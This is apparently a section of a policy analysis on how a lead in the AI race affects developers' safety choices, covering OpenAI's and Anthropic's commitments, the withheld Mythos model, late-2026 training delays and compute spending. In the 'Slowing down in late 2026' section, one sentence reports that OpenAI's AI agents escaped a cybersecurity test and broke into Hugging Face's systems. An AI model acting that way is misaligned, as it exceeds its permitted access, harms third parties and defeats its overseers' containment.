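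Individuals and teams may also respond differently to being ahead or behind. *"Success breeds success" or "Pride goes before a fall"?* (2015) reports that in a best-of-three contest, individuals who won the first round then performed worse, and those who lost it performed better. Teams showed neither effect. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examines professional teams and finds no support for the predictions that leading teams try harder or sabotage their rivals, or that trailing teams take more risks. An AI developer is an organisation, so the team results may be the better guide, and they give no reason to expect a large change in effort in either direction.

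### How far these games are from a decisive lead

The leads in the AI race game are small and easy to lose. If the leader chooses Safe and the rival chooses Unsafe, a one-step lead disappears in two rounds. No player can gain a decisive capability, so the game cannot test how a player with one would behave. The four-point head starts in Kassab and Xie's experiment are closer to a decisive lead, but the leader still could not stop the follower from investing.

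The AI race game also limits the harm from a setback to the winner, who loses their earnings, whereas in most race models a disaster harms every developer. The experiment therefore gives no evidence on whether a leader would protect other people, or how it would respond to a careless rival that could harm it. Players who are behind face no risk unless they catch up, which makes Unsafe more attractive to them than it would be if they could cause a disaster themselves.

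Players also have no separate safety budget and can reduce their risk only by moving more slowly, whereas a real developer could keep its speed and pay for more safety work. None of these games includes theft or a protector that covers losses, so they provide no evidence on security spending or moral hazard.

A closer test would assign large leads at random, let players buy safety without slowing down, and make a disaster cause losses for every player. It could also insure some players against part of those losses, to see whether they bought less safety.

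## What AI developers have promised and done with a lead

Two AI developers have been clearly ahead of their rivals in recent years, OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic for some months in 2026. While it was ahead, OpenAI promised a large amount of compute to safety research and reportedly did not deliver it. Anthropic kept its best model off the general market for about four months. Neither company could have stopped its rivals from catching up, so their conduct shows only what developers do with a temporary lead.

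### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

This promise matters only when OpenAI is behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions because the second team might otherwise overtake it. A second team that had promised to help the leader would remove that threat, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough to deserve its help.

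OpenAI cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), along with a cap on its shareholders' returns, which was meant to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. Like the windfall pledge that Bova and colleagues modelled, the cap makes winning worth less. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025, and also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but the principles OpenAI published that April omit the promise to step aside, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out.

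OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has included another clause about rivals since April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. A lead makes this clause harder to use, because a rival that is months behind has no comparable system to release.

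In 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that, regardless of what other developers did, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main argument was that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, and that less responsible developers could then take the lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

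Version 3.0 kept a narrower promise. According to Time, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model pauses under almost the same conditions. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, still the latest in early November, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company judges for itself whether it is ahead, and it can rewrite the policy. It revised version 3.0 four times by July, although it described the first round of changes as minor.

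Anthropic later pledged, by June 2026, to slow down if every rival did too. According to the software blog techtrenches.dev, the company would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. A lead could make refusal more likely, since in Roussel and colleagues' model, a developer that is behind becomes less willing to pause as the gap widens.

| Commitment | When it applies | Effect of having a lead |
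|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: stop competing and assist | Another careful project is close to AGI | OpenAI has nobody to assist |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: may relax safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI has less excuse to relax them |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise: pause (dropped in 2026) | Safeguards are not ready | Pausing costs less |
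| Anthropic's 2026 policy: delay | Anthropic is ahead and the risk is significant | The promise can take effect |
| Anthropic's later pledge: slow down | Every rival slows down too | Distant rivals have more reason to refuse |

### OpenAI after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its rivals took about a year to match it. Google made its strongest Gemini model available in February 2024. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' choices between answers from two unnamed models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for months before release, so its private lead may have been longer.

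In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a task it called superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

The words "to date" made the pledge smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 capacity and its total compute had then doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the team's share would have fallen to 5% after a year and to just over 1% after two.

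Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never came close to receiving even this 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

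One would expect this pledge from a leader that gives up little by doing safety work. OpenAI's failure to keep it suggests that the work meant giving up more, perhaps because OpenAI needed the same chips for ChatGPT's customers and new products, as in Gan's model of compute allocation. But there are other explanations. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which probably hurt the team. And Leike's complaints were about the first months of 2024, when OpenAI's lead was disappearing.

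### Anthropic and Claude Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause. It made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic reported in April that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its partners in Project Glasswing, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, were to find and fix such flaws before attackers did. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer initially withheld from the public altogether. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had a fairly good idea of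 what its model could do.

Estimates of Anthropic's lead at the time vary. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The writer Ramez Naam put Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models on a scale that combines many benchmarks, in an analysis that Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Mythos #3*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the comparison meant much. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, expected that three to five developers, all American, could build a similar system within a few months.

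The lead over China lasted longer. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such models and four months after it began selling them widely.

Holding Mythos back is the clearest case of a leading AI developer giving up income for safety, and its lead helps to explain the decision in two ways. First, customers who could not buy Mythos had no equally good model to switch to, at least at first, so Anthropic lost less income by waiting. This is a lower price of caution (p in the budget model). Second, the lead made Mythos more dangerous to release. Withholding it would have protected very few people if a rival had already been selling an equally good hacking tool. This greater danger is a higher D in the budget model, and it would have made Anthropic more careful even if caution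 had cost as much as in a close race.

Most of the harm from a careless release would have fallen on people outside Anthropic. But a developer that considered only its own losses might still have worried about lawsuits, angry customers and government intervention, so the decision does not prove that Anthropic gave much weight to harm to others.

Anthropic also gave up less by delaying release than it would have by stopping development. A developer can use an unreleased model in its own research, and competitors cannot train on that model's outputs. Anthropic therefore lost sales and part of its public lead, but the delay may have helped to protect its lead in research.

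### Slowing down in late 2026

The next changes followed a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard reported that OpenAI then temporarily slowed the scaling of its models and delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These delays look like responses to evidence of danger rather than to a comfortable lead.

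In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment (making the model behave as people intend). According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

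Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from teams that train and run models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now joining them. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* also reports that the company had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and was replacing outside software with its own. A company near the front was therefore spending more on security, as the theft models predict for a developer whose AI models have become more valuable.

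Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment, and wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days.

Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic were three months ahead, losing the full six weeks would use up almost half its lead.

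The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) gives its model's medians in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
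| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, for every model improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, for every model improvement | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

By this estimate, delaying the training run by six weeks delays the danger by only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the wait. Research continues during the wait, so the run can start with better methods and make up much of the lost time. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low and says the estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are highly uncertain.

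If the estimate is roughly right, the delay did little to reduce Anthropic's lead or postpone dangerous capabilities. It could still be worthwhile, because six weeks of security work makes theft harder.

Anthropic's research was also speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its own scaling policy. At double speed, a company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in 24 months. If it stopped all research for six weeks, which Anthropic did not do, it would still make about 21 months' worth.

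OpenAI reportedly shifted 5 to 10% of its compute to safety work. It had pledged 20% in 2023, but its total compute was much smaller then.

### Outside checks and the White House Accord

Most of these measures depend on the companies' own word. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and OpenAI followed. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same month, advocated similar steps across the industry. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could make it harder for a developer to race in secret.

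But evaluators alone do not limit anyone's speed. In Gan's modelling of the Accord, risk falls greatly only when all labs follow a common rule on research. Mowshowitz also reports that evaluators have had less access than promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

The US government has not supported a general slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States cannot pause because China will not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes President Trump as writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" China also objected, according to Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a state newspaper, saw Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

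### Caution in a close race

By November, no developer had much of a lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equaled roughly four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had about tied with Fable 5.2.

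In simple race models, developers are least cautious when rivals are this close, yet both companies had just taken some precautions that slowed them down. The accidents may have raised their estimates of the danger. They may also have expected each other to slow down, since Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all publicly backed Amodei's first essay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expecting a rival to slow down is enough to make pacing worthwhile when the danger is moderate. Or the precautions may have slowed the companies very little, as the AI Futures Project's estimate of the training delay suggests.

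Some current and former researchers thought the companies were doing too little. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, warned that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger. He believed the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. These criticisms don't show what the companies would have done with a decisive capability, which might have ended the race Coxon objected to.

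### Are the calls for restraint self-serving?

Critics say a leading company would want everyone to slow down out of self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A rule that held all developers to the same speed would tend to preserve their current ranking. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had gone further and accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules for their own benefit. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) disagreed and judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed what they said.

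Companies' lobbying does not always match what they ask for in public. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, gives the most detailed criticism of the training delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, so outsiders can't check that the company changed it. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, which listed it as a business risk. Five weeks later, the company presented the delay to the public as leadership on safety. Meanwhile, its model releases on 22 September and 9 November and its share offering on 19 November went ahead as planned. The blog accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, because a false statement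 in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay. The rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay, because the stock was joining several global indexes and index funds had to buy it that day.

Caution can be rational even when the motive is selfish. If Anthropic gains customers, recruits or favourable laws by being careful, then a developer that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to be careful. Amodei describes something similar in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead.

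A developer that takes precautions to win goodwill is rewarded only for those that outsiders notice. A publicised delay may win it as much goodwill as a much longer one, and it gains none from protections that nobody can see. OpenAI gained attention for its 20% compute pledge in July 2023, and ten months passed before Fortune reported that the compute had not arrived.

### Bills for chips that a leader cannot cancel

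None of these measures reduced what the companies spend on compute, and Anthropic would have struggled to cut its spending quickly. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

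Anthropic rents some of its compute on short-term contracts, which it could presumably let expire if it wanted fewer chips. It blamed its operating loss of $567 million in that quarter mainly on the high cost of these contracts. Under its long-term commitments, it can change only how it uses the chips, for example by cutting the share used for research.

These bills also pressure the company to keep selling better models. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and developers will have to earn a profit on their share. A leader with large fixed costs loses more from each month without a new product, which raises p again even when no rival is close.

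### When the government is an adversary

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The models of outside protection don't fit this case, because they assume that the stronger party wants to protect the developer.

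On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law, because it considered that designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

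The dispute overlapped with the restricted release of Mythos. Mowshowitz remarked in April that the government was trying to stop using Anthropic's products just when the company had a model that could help repair the government's systems. A government may therefore be willing to punish a leading developer that it needs.

An informal promise of rescue would be worth little to a developer in this position, so it would give the developer less reason to become careless. But the government punished Anthropic for wanting to limit how its models were used, not for careless work, and that discourages this form of caution. A lead over other companies does not protect a developer from such punishment and may make it more likely, because a government has the most reason to want control over the best model.
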